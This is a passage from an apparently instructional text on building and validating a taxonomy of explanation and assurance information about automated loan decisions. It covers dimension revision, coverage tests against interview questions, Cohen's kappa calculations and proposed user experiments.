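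| The share of refusals that reviewers overturn | Organisation | Accountable? | Test result | Judge |
| An ombudsman's finding that the bank handles complaints properly | Organisation | Accountable? | Outside body | Judge |
| The error rate for self-employed applicants in a university's test | System | Rely? | **Test result and outside body** | Judge |

The dimensions separate some items that are easy to confuse. The rerun of her application is about her own case, as a causal reason would be, but an unchanged result only rules out a cause, so the rerun belongs under reliance.

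How some information is classified depends heavily on the rules in force. The regulator's approval also shows the applicant who allowed the bank to use the software, which bears on accountability. It goes under reliance here because the regulator cannot change the bank's decision to refuse her. If applicants could appeal to the regulator, the bank would be giving her two pieces of information, one about reliance and one about accountability, and a survey should list them separately.

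### An error rate with two places

The last item fits two categories, which a taxonomy doesn't allow, because the university's error rate is a test result and also comes from an outside body. The researcher could add a rule that anything from an outside body goes in that category, but this would group the error rate with the regulator's approval, which contains no figures. The rule would defeat the taxonomy's purpose of separating the different things people want to know, since someone might want to know how often the software fails and not care about approval, or the reverse.

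The dimension itself is faulty because it combines who vouches for the information with how much of the evidence she sees. Splitting it into two dimensions gives every item exactly one place.

| | She receives a statement | She receives a measured result |
|---|---|---|
| **The bank vouches for it** | The debt that lowered her score; how much less debt would have led to approval; the entries in her file; the statement that the software is accurate; the reviewer's name; how to ask for a review | The rerun as a man's application; the bank's error rate; the share of refusals overturned |
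| **An outside body vouches for it** | The regulator's approval; the ombudsman's finding | The university's error rate |

The revised version has five dimensions and 108 possible combinations. The 12 items fill 11 of these, because the debt and the entries in her file fall into the same one. Most of the empty combinations are of no interest, but one, an ombudsman's statement about whether the refusal in her case was right, would be worth adding to a survey.

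### Testing the taxonomy on new questions

The last round divided a dimension, so the procedure requires another. The researcher should use items that played no part in building the taxonomy, preferably questions from people who have never seen it. The Austrian interviews about employment software and a wristband for older people are a possible source.

A question can be classified on only the first two dimensions. When someone asks how reliable the predictions are, the question is about the system and about reliance, but the answer could be a promise, the organisation's own figures or an outside test. Researchers who only ask people whether they want to know "how reliable the system is" therefore can't tell what evidence would satisfy them.

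Several of the Austrian questions are easy to classify. The job-seeker's question about a right of appeal concerns the organisation and accountability. The remark that the sample was presumably large enough concerns the system and reliance, even though it mentions data. The counsellor's question about the "regional labour market" feature is harder to classify, because it sounds like a request for a reason but led to a judgement about fairness. An interviewer could classify it by asking what the counsellor wanted the answer for.

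The taxonomy has no place for the question of what benefit society expected from the employment software, so the "question" dimension needs a fourth characteristic, "Should the organisation be using this system?" The bank's reasons for automating loan decisions would belong there too.

Eighteen of the 388 Austrian questions were about the intention behind a system. A taxonomy that covered all the others would have included more than 95% of the questions and still missed this subject. Researchers should therefore look at what the questions a taxonomy leaves out have in common before they accept a high coverage rate.

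Some questions that don't fit the taxonomy can be left out without revising it. For example, whether someone can shower with the wristband is a question about using a product. The taxonomy's stated purpose is to cover what people want to know about a decision, so the researcher can exclude that question. But a researcher could also dismiss every awkward question as irrelevant, so it is better to decide what falls outside the taxonomy before the test begins.

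### Agreement between coders

If the rules are clear, two people who apply them separately should usually put an item in the same category. For example, two coders who sort 100 new items by what the woman can do with them should agree on most of the items.

| | Coder B: contest | Coder B: change | Coder B: judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: contest** | 24 | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| **Coder A: change** | 3 | 15 | 2 | 20 |
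| **Coder A: judge** | 3 | 1 | 36 | 40 |
| **Total** | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 24 + 15 + 36 = 75 items, but they would have agreed on some by chance. Coder A chose "contest" for 40% of the items and coder B for 30%, so if their choices had been unrelated, both would have chosen it for 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% of them. The same calculation gives 4% for "change" and 20% for "judge", a total of 36%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

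kappa = (0.75 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The table is more useful than the kappa for improving the rules. The largest disagreement is over 12 items that coder A put under "contest" and coder B under "judge". They might be figures about other people's cases, such as an error rate for self-employed applicants, which coder A thought the woman could cite when asking for a review. A new rule could put all such figures under "judge". If coder A had followed it for all 12, agreement would have been 87% and kappa 0.79. But the coders would have to repeat the test on different items, because they now know the answers to these.

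Burgath and colleagues report 76% agreement and a kappa of 0.72 for their five software categories. They use Brennan and Prediger's kappa, which assumes that coders who guess choose every category equally often. With five categories and a "no need" option, chance agreement is one in six, so kappa is (0.763 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.72. Cohen's kappa accounts for the fact that the coders chose some categories much more often than others. It would be roughly 0.65 if the two coders used each category at similar rates. The agreement is still reasonably good, but readers should not compare the 0.72 with a Cohen's kappa from another study.

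An overall agreement figure can also hide a category that coders apply inconsistently. Burgath and colleagues' coders chose "user interface" only twice, each time for a different item. Two choices are too few to judge that category, but an overall figure could hide the same disagreement about a rare type such as approval by a regulator. Researchers who care about assurance information should include enough of it in the test and report agreement for each type.

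Both coders were experienced in explainability research. People with the same training may agree because they fill gaps in the rules in the same way. If a taxonomy is meant for survey writers, some of the coders should be survey writers who have only the written rules. Even perfect agreement would not mean that the categories matter to a decision subject, since coders could also agree perfectly on how many words each item contains.

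### An experiment with different types of information

Researchers could test whether the distinctions matter by giving people different types of information and measuring whether they achieve their goals. The researchers could build a loan system themselves, so that they know which refusals are wrong and how accurate the software is. Participants would play refused applicants, each with one task.

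| Task | What the researchers vary | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Contest: decide whether to challenge the refusal | In half the cases, a mistake in the applicant's file caused the refusal | Challenging a wrong refusal, or accepting a right one |
| Change: choose one thing to change before applying again | Which change would be enough | The software approves the new application |
| Judge: decide whether to rely on the software or pay for a second opinion | The software is right 95% or 60% of the time | Relying on the good software, or paying when it is the poor one |

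For each task, one group learns only that the bank refused the loan. Three other groups also receive one item each, from the "contest", "change" and "judge" categories respectively. The three tasks therefore require 12 groups. If the categories are useful, each type of item should help most with its own task.

The results could also show that two categories belong together. For example, a "change" item can reveal a mistake if it names a debt that the applicant doesn't have. If "change" items help people find mistakes just as well as "contest" items do, and "contest" items are just as useful for choosing a change, the researchers should merge the two categories or find a better way to divide them.

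If 50% of people succeed without help and 65% succeed with the right item, the experiment would need about 170 people in each group, or roughly 2,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more people to establish that an item helps more with one task than with another.

Participants should also rate their satisfaction with the information, but the researchers should not treat a high rating as success. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, separates measures of an explanation's quality from measures of its effects on people. An explanation may do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. For example, a participant might be very satisfied with a clear account of which debt lowered her score and still rely on software that is wrong 40% of the time.

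A similar experiment could test the distinction between who vouches for information and how much of the evidence people see. Participants would receive the error rate reported by the bank, the error rate reported by the university, or only the regulator's approval. For the source to matter, some of the banks' figures would have to be too favourable, as they might be in reality, and participants would have to know this was possible. The regulator would also have to approve some poor systems. The researchers could then see which kind of information best helps people avoid the poor systems, and whether people trust that kind most.

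These experiments assign people a purpose, but real applicants have their own. To measure what people want to know, researchers would have to let refused applicants choose which items to open, each of which would take a minute or two. They should offer reasons, error rates, approvals and routes of appeal side by side, in a different order for each person, and count the people who open nothing.
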